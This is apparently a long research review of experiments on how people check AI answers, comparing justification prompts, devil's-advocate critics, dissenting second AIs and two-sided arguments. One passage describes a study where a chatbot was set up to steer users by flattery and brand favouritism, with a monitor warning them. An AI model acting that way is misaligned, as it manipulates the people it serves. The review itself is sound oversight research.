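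Students who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among those who didn't. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The share of correct decisions rose from 58% to about 73%, and $d'$, calculated from these averages, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3. Greater reluctance to accept suggestions can't explain these results, because it would have reduced acceptance of the sound ones too.

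The point estimates satisfy the break-even condition for an AI of any accuracy, since $g$ is 24 points and $l$ is slightly negative. But the data are also consistent with a small loss. At the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval, writing reasons would lower acceptance of sound suggestions by about five points, and the requirement would improve overall accuracy only if fewer than about 83% of suggestions were sound.

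It's also harder to do better than accepting every suggestion when the AI is more accurate. Half the suggestions were flawed, so a student who accepted everything would have been right 50% of the time. If the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions stayed the same, students who wrote reasons would do better than that strategy until about 81% of suggestions were sound, and students who didn't write reasons would do better until about 65% were. With 90% of suggestions sound, writing reasons would raise the share of correct decisions from 76% to 83%, but accepting everything would be right 90% of the time. The acceptance rates might change, though, because students who rarely saw a flawed suggestion might put less effort into looking for one.

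Asking students to justify their decisions still isn't consider-the-opposite, because they could write reasons on either side. It may have worked because writing takes time, or because being asked for a reason hinted that something was wrong. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of justifying a decision from the effect of the time and effort it takes, and they propose a further test in which some students write something equally long that doesn't evaluate the suggestion. They argue that suspicion alone would have made students reject more of the sound suggestions too.

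Many of the reasons were weak. Students accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", or repeated the benefit the AI had promised. Some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Of those who rejected the made-up theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be factually wrong. Another common complaint was that the theory didn't suit their argument, which was the only reason 18 students gave. One asked why they would include evidence against their own side. That student was right to reject this theory, but would reject a genuine one for the same reason.

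The flaws also differed in what students needed to know to find them. Most students who rejected the misinterpreted results identified the mistake in the reasoning, which they could see from the suggestion alone. But students could recognise a made-up theory only if they knew the field or looked the theory up. A manager with no legal training might notice that an AI's argument contradicts itself, but not that it misstates the law.

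Requiring people to write a response did not clearly help in a different setting. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot set up to steer their choices, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. In some groups, a separate monitoring system warned people when it detected such tactics. People went along with the steering 71.7% of the time without any intervention and 53.7% of the time with warnings. When the warnings also required a written reply, the rate was 63.0%, which didn't differ significantly from either figure.

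With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that writing a reply made the warnings less effective, but it gives no sign that writing one helped. The task also differed from the students', because people were replying to a warning in the middle of a conversation rather than explaining a decision they had to make anyway. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured only choices that the chatbot was trying to steer, so the results don't show whether the warnings would also have put people off good advice.

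### Checking assumptions and asking "what if?"

AI systems increasingly plan a task before carrying it out, and a user can check the plan for mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues tested two prompts for checking such plans on 214 people. Each person reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. The plans for three of the tasks each had one planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps.

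Everyone first rated how ready the AI's work was. The assumptions group then chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either in their own words or by picking from options GPT-4o had written. The what-if group picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, which the researchers checked against the planted errors.

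| Measure | Order of the four groups, best to worst | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (finding the error, or correctly finding none) | Assumptions, both, no prompt, what-if | Assumptions better than what-if |
| Over-reliance (accepting work with an error) | Assumptions best, what-if worst | Assumptions better than what-if |
| Under-reliance (rejecting work without one) | Assumptions, both, what-if, no prompt | None |

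The paper's summary is that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the only reliable difference was between the two prompts. Neither differed significantly from no prompt. The assumptions prompt may have helped a little, the what-if prompt may have hurt a little, or both. People were no more likely to reject the error-free work after either prompt, which is mildly reassuring. Since neither prompt reliably changed either kind of error compared with the control group, there is no dependable $g$ or $l$ to put into the break-even condition. The conditions were also very favourable to a challenge, because with errors in three plans out of five, $g$ needed to be only two thirds of $l$ to break even.

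The appendix makes the result harder to interpret. A statistical model there, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, estimates accuracy at 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt. This order is the exact reverse of the one in the main text, although Ghosh and colleagues call the two consistent.

Most likely, the model predicts mistakes and the appendix mislabels them as correct answers. The model's results for the tasks are also reversed, with higher "accuracy" on the plans that contained errors. If so, the assumptions prompt did better than no prompt after all. But the appendix gives two very different p-values for that comparison, 0.002 and 0.33, so it is weak evidence that the prompt helped.

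People rated the combination of both prompts as significantly more helpful than either prompt alone, yet it didn't reliably improve their judgments. In separate interviews with 12 people, some said that the assumptions prompt gave their checking more structure. One went back to a step and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source material. The assumptions prompt could produce better objections to wrong answers than to right ones because people can compare an assumption with the source once they have written it down. The what-if prompt gives them less to compare, because every step of a good plan would also cause trouble if it failed.

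### Where forcing functions have failed

The clearest contrary evidence comes from an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in decisions about psychiatric patients with the help of biased AI recommendations. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people low in *need for cognition*, the inclination to put effort into thinking. The experiment measured bias rather than the share of right and wrong recommendations people accepted, so the break-even condition can't be applied to it.

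*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, an earlier experiment, shows how such a bias passes from the AI to the person. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in mental health crises. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. With recommendations from a biased AI, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same AI gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, their decisions stayed unbiased, even though no one was asked to think harder.

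Bias may be especially hard to catch with forcing functions. A recommendation to call the police can look reasonable in any single case, however long a reviewer thinks about it, and the bias shows only when someone compares cases. Lord and colleagues' version of consider-the-opposite might work better, because a reviewer could ask whether they would accept the same recommendation for a patient from a different group.

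*Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models in decision-making, notes that forcing functions made automation bias worse in some studies.

Another approach is to question the reviewer's reasoning instead of the AI's. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built a system that asks people for their argument about a house's price, looks for gaps and conflicts in it, and questions them about what it finds. It can also suggest corrections, but it doesn't show its own price estimate. Compared with more traditional AI support, the system reduced over-reliance, but it also demanded more mental effort and may have increased under-reliance. Less over-reliance and more under-reliance could both result from people becoming less willing to accept AI advice, without getting any better at telling good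 advice from bad.

These methods also seem to help some people much more than others. Buçinca and colleagues found larger average benefits for people with a high need for cognition. Tian and colleagues found that their system reduced over-reliance mostly among people who knew more about housing, were very familiar with AI, or had more education. Tao and colleagues suspect that written reasons mainly help students who already know the subject, although they couldn't test this because the students were anonymous. Their suspicion would fit the car-expert study, whose participants had years of experience in the trade.

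### The instruction nobody gave

These experiments show that people can become better at judging AI suggestions when they have to explain each decision, at least when half of the suggestions are flawed. No reviewer was told to list reasons why the AI's answer was wrong, so the experiments don't show whether asking specifically for objections would work better or worse.

A student who accepts a flawed suggestion can satisfy the justification requirement by giving a reason in its favour. A request for objections would prevent this, but it would also make students object to sound suggestions. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students were free to endorse the sound suggestions, which may be why they kept accepting them.

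An experiment could settle this by comparing reviewers who list objections, reviewers who justify their decision either way, and reviewers who write about something unrelated for the same length of time. Most of the AI's answers would have to be right, as they are in ordinary use, for the experiment to measure well how many good answers reviewers reject because of their objections. This is a risk because an objection such as "not really necessary" can be made to a sound suggestion as easily as to a bad one.

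## Does a second voice arguing against the AI's recommendation help?

If a reviewer can't think of a good objection, someone else can supply one. In the hotel case, a second AI could write three objections to the first AI's "yes" in seconds, including points of contract law that the manager has never heard of. This only partly makes up for the manager's lack of knowledge, because the manager still has to judge whether the objections are any good.

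The experiments from 2023 and 2024 used AI systems far weaker than those of late 2026, so they are outdated as evidence of how good a machine critic can be. They are still useful for showing how people react to one.

### Four critics in a group chat

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, added an LLM critic to group discussions. 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member read a defendant's profile and made a prediction. The group then saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp and discussed the case by text. The members' final votes decided the group's answer.

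Some groups had no critic, and the others had one of four devil's advocates built on GPT-3.5. Two opposed RiskComp's prediction, and two opposed whatever most of the group had first predicted. In each pair, one version was static and posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing afterwards. The other was interactive: it checked each message and replied only if the writer was defending the prediction it had to oppose.

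Only the interactive critic of RiskComp significantly raised accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations of groups' results on a case (p = 0.047). A right-or-wrong result has a standard deviation of about a half at most, so the gain was probably no more than seven percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.002 to 0.269, almost includes zero.

The number of comparisons weakens this result further. The main analysis compared each of four critics with no critic on three outcomes: accuracy, acceptance of right predictions and acceptance of wrong ones. If no critic had any effect, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. These tests overlap, so the real chance is probably lower. Even if only the four accuracy tests count, a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

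The main reason to have a devil's advocate is to reduce acceptance of wrong predictions, and no version did so significantly. The next strongest result was that groups with the static critic of RiskComp accepted *more* of RiskComp's correct predictions, but this was not significant (p = 0.062). Weak objections may have reassured these groups, because an answer looks safer when three criticisms of it fail, but the difference may also be chance.

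RiskComp was often wrong, which made the test easy for a critic. The researchers had left Black defendants with few previous offences out of its training data, and it was correct for only 37.5% of these defendants in the experiment, compared with 62.5% of the others. Given the mix of cases each group saw, its average accuracy was about 56%, so a challenge would break even if $g$ were only 1.3 times $l$.

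The critic also helped least where RiskComp most needed correcting, since accuracy improved mainly for the kinds of defendants RiskComp had been trained on. Chiang and colleagues point out that the critic had RiskComp's predictions but no information about its training data. In one group, the static critic asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. This was a good question, but neither the critic nor the group had the information to answer it.

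Groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp had the most accurate results but rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in groups with the static critic. They also found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a critic did (3.82 against 4.41), although they wrote about 200 words more. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused discomfort. An organisation that chose among these critics by users' ratings of their own performance would have rejected the only one with a measured benefit.

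Some participants lost patience with the critic. One group decided to ignore it when it kept repeating itself, and a member wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." The results cover only groups in which at least two people finished, and the researchers didn't ask those who dropped out why. If the critic drove some people away, the groups that remained may have been unusually tolerant of it.

### Criticising the AI or criticising the reviewer

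A devil's advocate can also oppose the reviewer's own first answer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested this on 140 people who sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants chose a category, got help from an AI, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 90% of the time for some participants and 65% of the time for others. People working alone were right about 80% of the time.

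One group saw the AI's recommendation, with the words for and against it highlighted. Another group had a devil's advocate, which never showed the AI's recommendation. After a person chose a category, the devil's advocate highlighted words that counted against that choice and marked one other category to consider. It did this every time, even when the AI's own analysis matched the person's choice.

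When the AI was 90% accurate, final accuracy was significantly lower with the devil's advocate than with plain recommendations. When it was 65% accurate, the two did not differ significantly, but a third version, which set out evidence for and against every category, did better than the devil's advocate.

The difference between this critic and a critic of the AI's answer is easiest to see in the hotel case.

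| Manager's first answer | AI's answer | A critic of the AI argues for | A critic of the manager argues for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Contract | No contract | No contract |
| No contract | Contract | No contract | Contract |

When the manager and the AI agree, a critic of the AI and a critic of the manager make the same case. When the manager and the AI disagree, the AI's critic sides with the manager and the manager's critic sides with the AI. If the AI is very accurate, a critic of the manager should be more useful, because a manager who disagrees with such an AI is often wrong.

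The critic in this experiment lost that advantage because it objected every time. Someone who chose "politics" and then saw words against "politics" couldn't tell whether the AI actually disagreed. A plain recommendation from an AI that is right 90% of the time would have made that clear. People's first choices were right about 80% of the time, so about the same share of criticisms were aimed at right answers. To improve on those first choices, the criticism had to correct a share of the wrong ones more than four times as large as the share of right ones it overturned.

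With the 65% AI, the devil's advocate reduced over-reliance compared with plain recommendations. But Ma and colleagues counted any wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was also wrong on that item. People with the devil's advocate never saw the AI's answer, so they could hardly have relied on it in the usual sense.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a manager who sees both the AI's answer and a critique of it. It does show that replacing a good recommendation with constant criticism of the reviewer can make the reviewer less accurate.

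### Constant and selective challenge

Both critics of RiskComp had to oppose its prediction in every case. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested a milder challenge, a second opinion that sometimes agreed with the AI and sometimes didn't. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first two experiments, with 428 and 516 people, those who always saw a second opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. In the first experiment, overall accuracy did not change significantly, though decisions took longer.

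The results differed little whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. The same pattern would appear if people raised their threshold for accepting the AI's recommendations. Lu and colleagues found that second opinions often disagreed with the AI when the AI was right, which probably limited their benefit.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once sometimes showed less over-reliance without more under-reliance, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Across everyone who had the option, including people who never used it, the results resembled those of the first two experiments. People who choose to ask for help may be more careful reviewers to begin with, although the researchers compared them with similar people who didn't have the option.

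A challenge offered only on request will probably miss the reviewers who most need it, because people who feel sure of a wrong answer are unlikely to ask. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to reach these reviewers by challenging them only when their trust in the AI was high.

Their participants worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. University-educated members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy. One version was right 71% of the time, and another, which overstated its confidence, was right 64% of the time.

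When doctors and the AI disagreed at first, the doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust in it was high and 8% if their trust was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses.

The researchers then added *counter-explanations*, in which GPT-4o gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Some participants always saw them, some never did, and some saw them only after rating their trust at 9 or 10. At those high-trust moments, selective counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and improved final accuracy by 8–20%, compared with showing none. Showing them every time generally helped less, and with the overconfident AI it left people worse off at high-trust moments than showing none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop closely examining counter-explanations that always appear.

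This is the best evidence that a challenge should be selective, but the analysis covered only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. The researchers excluded the other cases because people who agree with an AI almost always stick to their answer, which may no longer be true once a counter-explanation appears. If the counter-explanation led some people to abandon correct answers they shared with the AI, the analysis would not show that harm. It would also leave out any shared mistakes that the challenge corrected, and those are the errors for which a reviewer most needs a second voice.

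The experiment also randomized which condition people were in, but not when they reported high trust. Counter-explanations can change how much people trust the AI, so people who still rate their trust at 9 out of 10 after seeing many of them may differ from people who give that rating after seeing none. This difference could account for some of the gap between constant and selective challenge.

A typical counter-explanation gave a reason for the AI's diagnosis before raising a doubt about it. The two error rates added together fell by 19–36%, more than over-reliance did, so in at least some of the tests people must also have accepted more of the AI's *right* answers. Including a reason for the diagnosis may explain this, since arguing only against the AI's answer would be unlikely to have that effect.

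In a separate experiment on the science questions, a forced ten-second wait after the AI's answer, used only when trust was high, also reduced errors and improved accuracy, even though it gave people no new information. Telling people with low trust that "the AI is thinking" before its answer appeared did not help. The researchers didn't compare the wait with counter-explanations that took equally long to read, so it's unclear how much of the counter-explanations' benefit, if any, came from the objections rather than the time spent reading them.

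The selective approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is very small by the standards of late 2026. People saw an argument for the model's answer when their trust was low and an argument for the other answer when their trust was high. When trust was high, over-reliance fell from 56% to 42%. Accuracy across high-trust and low-trust moments combined rose from 58% to 68%.

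This method requires a measure of how much the reviewer trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason asked reviewers after every problem, which would be tiresome in ordinary work. They also tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of answers, but none reliably identified when trust was high. High trust isn't necessarily a mistake. A reviewer who rates their trust at 10 out of 10 has judged well if the AI is right 99% of the time, and Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than its user.

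Another option is to challenge the AI's answer when there is a sign that it is doubtful, because a challenge is more likely to help where the AI is often wrong. Disagreement between the reviewer and the AI is one such sign, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to use it without any argument. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person independently breaks the tie. Across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time, this was more accurate than showing the AI's advice to the first person. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person tended to agree with the AI, whereas first people who were shown its advice seldom changed their answers.

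People who saw the AI's advice were better at rejecting it when it was wrong, but such cases were too rare to make up the difference. But the tie-break, like the conflict rule that Kokje and colleagues tested, misses mistakes that the person and the AI share.

### When two AI systems disagree

A second AI could cover some of that blind spot by giving its own answer to the question. Unlike a devil's advocate, it can agree with the first AI, so its objection can be evidence that the first AI is wrong, much as authentic dissent can be among people.

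*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) tested the effect of a second, dissenting AI on 178 people who judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews and the same AI predictions, eight of which were wrong. One group also saw the words that supported each prediction. Another saw those words and then the opposite prediction from a second AI, with its own supporting words. People who saw the second AI's predictions accepted significantly fewer of the first AI's wrong predictions, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

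Reingold and colleagues take the stable accuracy as a sign that the dissent did more than make people reject right predictions. But if accuracy stayed the same, people must have lost as many right answers as they gained. With 12 right predictions and eight wrong ones, $l$ was then about two thirds of $g$, the break-even ratio for an AI that is right 60% of the time. With a more accurate first AI, the same reactions would have lowered people's accuracy.

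The researchers had chosen only reviews on which the two AIs disagreed. Because there were only two possible answers, the second AI was wrong whenever the first was right, which was the case on 12 of the 20 reviews. The two disagreed on only 10% of reviews in the full test set, so the dissent would appear much less often in ordinary use.

It seemed to matter that the dissent came from a separate AI. Another group saw the first AI's own evidence for and against its prediction, and accepted more of its wrong predictions than people who saw the second AI's dissent. Contrary evidence therefore can't fully explain the effect. People may have reacted mainly to learning that another AI disagreed.

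*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) shows the same trade-off more directly. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Some received advice from a panel of three AIs, each right 70% of the time. The table compares unanimous panels with panels that had one dissenter, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

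| Task | Switched to the majority when it was right (unanimous → one dissenter) | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong (unanimous → one dissenter) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% → 46% | 21% → 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% → 31% | 42% → 75% |
| Speed dating | 59% → 37% | 32% → 65% |

With one dissenter, people resisted advice far more often, whether it was right or wrong. The $d'$ calculated from these averages is below 0.5 in every case and mostly close to zero, so people could barely tell a right majority from a wrong one, with or without a dissenter. Because the dissent arose naturally, the cases with a dissenter were different from those without one, and probably harder.

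People still made better final decisions with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks (73.7% against 70.6% on the income task), perhaps because a majority of three is more often right than a single adviser. Five AIs were no better than three. When the five split three to two, their advice didn't significantly improve people's accuracy.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a less artificial setting, a quiz tournament. Teams of experienced trivia players gave an answer, saw answers and explanations from two different AIs, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Teams switched to AI advice 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was correct.

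The manager's problem is closest to the cases where a team was wrong and one AI agreed with it. When the other AI had the right answer, the team failed to adopt it 64.5% of the time. A manager who shares the first AI's mistake might dismiss a correct objection from a second AI just as often. But the tournament wasn't a controlled experiment, and questions on which two AIs disagree probably differ in other ways from questions on which they agree.

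A second AI can also do harm by agreeing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model gave three separate assessments of each car, one from the photographs, one from the specifications and one from both. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the other two.

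When people saw the photograph and specification assessments agree, their acceptance of right advice rose from 71% to 80%, but their rejection of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25%. Seeing the assessments disagree had no effect. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but people treated it as if it were. Disagreement was equally uninformative, so people had good reason to ignore it, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would use disagreement that did predict errors.

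Accepting more recommendations raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the cars where the assessments agreed, because the AI was usually right. But participants' average accuracy ranged from 62% to 67% across the four conditions, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

A critic that challenges only doubtful answers may pose a similar risk, because reviewers may take its silence as approval. That inference is reasonable if the critic finds most errors, but misleading if the critic is a copy of the first AI and makes the same mistakes.

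To benefit from a real disagreement, a reviewer has to work out which AI is right, and the quiz players often relied on the wrong cues. The coherence of an AI's reasoning was a good predictor of whether its answer was correct, but players were drawn to explanations that quoted the question or used similar words. When they followed the AIs' stated confidence, they were right only 52% of the time. They improved with practice: when the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75% by the end. But these players had several rounds to see which AIs got answers right, whereas the hotel manager may never find out whether there was a contract.

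## Is it better to show arguments for both answers?

A critic who argues against every answer gives the reviewer no hint about which answers deserve criticism. Two-sided presentation instead gives the reviewer an argument for each answer. The hotel manager would read one argument that the emails made a contract and another that they didn't, and then compare them.

The comparison is where the benefit should come from. A manager who reads one fluent argument can't tell whether an AI could argue just as fluently for the opposite. Suppose that arguments for right answers are on average $d$ more convincing than arguments for wrong ones, and that individual arguments vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who sees only the AI's argument then has a discrimination of $d$. A reviewer who sees both arguments can subtract one from the other. The difference averages $+d$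 when the AI is right and $-d$ when it is wrong, and if the two arguments vary independently, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$. That gives

$$d'=\frac{2d}{\sqrt{2}}=\sqrt{2}\,d.$$

With $d=1$ and an AI that is right half the time, the second argument would raise the reviewer's best possible accuracy from 69% to 76%. But if the AI can argue equally well for right and wrong answers, $d$ is zero and the second argument doesn't improve accuracy.

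On a two-answer question, a reviewer who has the AI's explanation and a critic's objections already has some material for each side. Showing a matching argument for each answer mainly changes how the two answers appear. A critique suggests that the AI's answer may be wrong, which may lead people to reject more answers, good or bad. Matching arguments don't suggest this, especially if the AI doesn't reveal which answer it prefers.

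### Both arguments, then a conversation with the AI

The experiment by Recchia and colleagues is also the most direct test of balanced arguments in AI oversight. In it, 192 people questioned a model, GPT-3.5, that was right three times out of four when asked directly. Each person got four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own answer and said how likely it was to be right. Half of them then read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model freely and answered again, knowing that it was usually but not always right.

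People who read both arguments gave correct final answers 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who didn't. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but only the group without them scored significantly below the 75% deference baseline.

The overall figures combine two very different cases, questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. Of the 192 questions the model got wrong, participants in the two groups together answered 72 correctly. Subtracting these from the totals gives their accuracy on the rest.

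| | Model right (576 cases) | Model wrong (192 cases) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every answer | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| All participants | about 82% | 37.5% | 71% |

Participants gained about 9 points of overall accuracy by correcting the model's errors, and lost about 13 by abandoning its right answers.

An unplanned exploratory analysis found that people who read both arguments were more accurate where the model was wrong (p < 0.001), with no matching loss where it was right. The paper shows the size of this gain only in a chart, but the averages allow an estimate. If the arguments changed nothing where the model was right, the whole four-point difference came from the quarter of cases where it was wrong. Accuracy in those cases would have been about 30% without the arguments and 46% with them.

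A gap of 16 points between two groups of 96 cases would normally give a p-value of about 0.02, so the real gap was probably larger, perhaps 23 points. In that case, the group that read the arguments must also have lost about two points of accuracy where the model was right. On either estimate, $g$ is more than three times $l$, as the break-even condition requires for an AI that is right 75% of the time. But this follows from the four-point difference in overall accuracy, which could easily be due to chance.

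Even on the favourable estimate, people who saw the arguments were less accurate than they would have been if they had always accepted the model's answer. People who kept 82% of the model's right answers would have needed to correct about 54% of its wrong ones to match the 75% accuracy of always accepting its answer.

Changes in the stated probabilities suggest that the arguments made people more cautious in general. Someone who began undecided would have ended about 83% sure of the model's answer without the arguments and about 74% sure with them. The researchers had predicted that the arguments would widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far towards wrong ones, but they found no significant evidence of this. People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, because the other group had confidently deferred to a model that was usually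 right.

In 20 of the 72 corrections, the person didn't really catch an error. The model had got the question wrong earlier, but it gave the right answer during the conversation and didn't overtly contradict itself afterwards. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. These methods would be less useful against a model that is wrong but consistent.

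GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper appeared, and its arguments for wrong answers may have been easier to see through than a current model's. Participants also couldn't look anything up. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues treat the experiment as preliminary and warn that the lack of an overall benefit is only weak evidence about more elaborate methods, such as debates with several turns.

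### Evidence without a recommendation

Participants in that experiment could ask the model which answer it preferred. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that the AI should usually not reveal its preference. Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller described the two at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

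That vote is weak evidence that Prudence would lead to better decisions, because the description favours Prudence and people's ratings of AI help often don't match its effect on their accuracy. Miller's main argument is that people make sense of something puzzling by thinking of possible explanations and looking for evidence that supports or rules out each one. A doctor given a recommendation with an explanation has to work out why the AI reached its diagnosis, whereas one given evidence for and against several diagnoses can work on what is wrong with the patient.

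Miller calls this approach *evaluative AI*. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes how it might work for a skin complaint. The system rules out unlikely conditions, lists several plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and sets out the evidence for and against each. The doctor makes the diagnosis. In the hotel case, the system would list the word "Agreed" and the matching price as evidence for a contract, and the changed date and the supplier's silence as evidence against one.

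A system can put a number on each item with the *weight of evidence*, which for a piece of evidence $e$ and a hypothesis $h$ is

$$\log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not }h)}.$$

A positive number supports the hypothesis and a negative number counts against it. Suppose suppliers who accept a new delivery date fail to reply 20% of the time, and those who don't accept it fail to reply 60% of the time. The ratio is one third and its logarithm is negative, so silence counts against a contract.

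*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports the first controlled test of Miller's proposal, using a system built on these weights. People decided more accurately with it than with ordinary recommendations. They relied less on wrong output but rejected correct output slightly more often, which is a familiar trade-off. When an AI is very accurate, its recommendation may be the most useful thing it can offer, and evaluative AI withholds it. Miller intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions, where someone is accountable for the outcome and has time to explore the options. It would suit the manager better than a reviewer who checks hundreds of answers a day.

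The approach also depends on people reading the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite earlier research in which people opened links to sources only 22–28% of the time. In their own experiment, 208 people judged an AI fact-checker's verdicts, with two passages of evidence one click away on the same screen. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64% of the participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants overwhelmingly called the evidence their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong.

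In pilot sessions, some people focused so much on the evidence that they neglected the AI's verdict and explanation. Warren and colleagues wanted to study how people used the AI, so they changed the task to prevent this. But the pilot behavior is encouraging for anyone who wants reviewers to judge independently.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy changes when an AI's verdict is left out. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built an AI that checks sentences from a chatbot's replies. It searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. It judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater.

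The researchers then looked at the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these, so people had a better chance of improving on it. Different groups of about 72 raters saw different parts of its output. The table shows how accurate each group was.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
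| Search results and quotations, no verdict | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
| Two write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Evidence without a verdict helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. It was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, which rose to 73.3%. The exact size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives 69.3% for raters with no help, but the two figures in the first row of the table average about 67%.

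The raters who saw two write-ups were most like a reviewer who gets an argument for each answer. One write-up argued that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, each with its own evidence and reasoning. Seeing both avoided the over-reliance that a single write-up caused, but also removed the benefit. Raters did significantly worse with the two write-ups than with evidence alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the write-ups.

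The AI wrote both arguments, and one of them had to defend a false verdict. The quotations came word for word from web pages, and raters knew this. The AI could still choose misleading passages, but it couldn't invent them. The evidence can also be useful when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right page and misread it. A rater who sees only the quotation can still read it correctly.

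The study also beat the deference baseline. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when it was confident, and otherwise took a majority vote of raters who had seen the evidence. This was right 91.3% of the time across the whole set, compared with 87.7% for accepting every verdict. With unaided raters, the combined figure was 89.3%, so roughly half of the improvement came from sending people the sentences on which the AI wasn't confident, and half from showing them evidence.

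By a later round, the same pool of raters had become more skilled, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than they were without help. The best way to present an AI's work may therefore change as its reviewers gain experience.

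### Two candidate answers

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried showing people more than one answer on a wider range of questions, including general knowledge, long reading passages, graduate-level science and conversations that might contain deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

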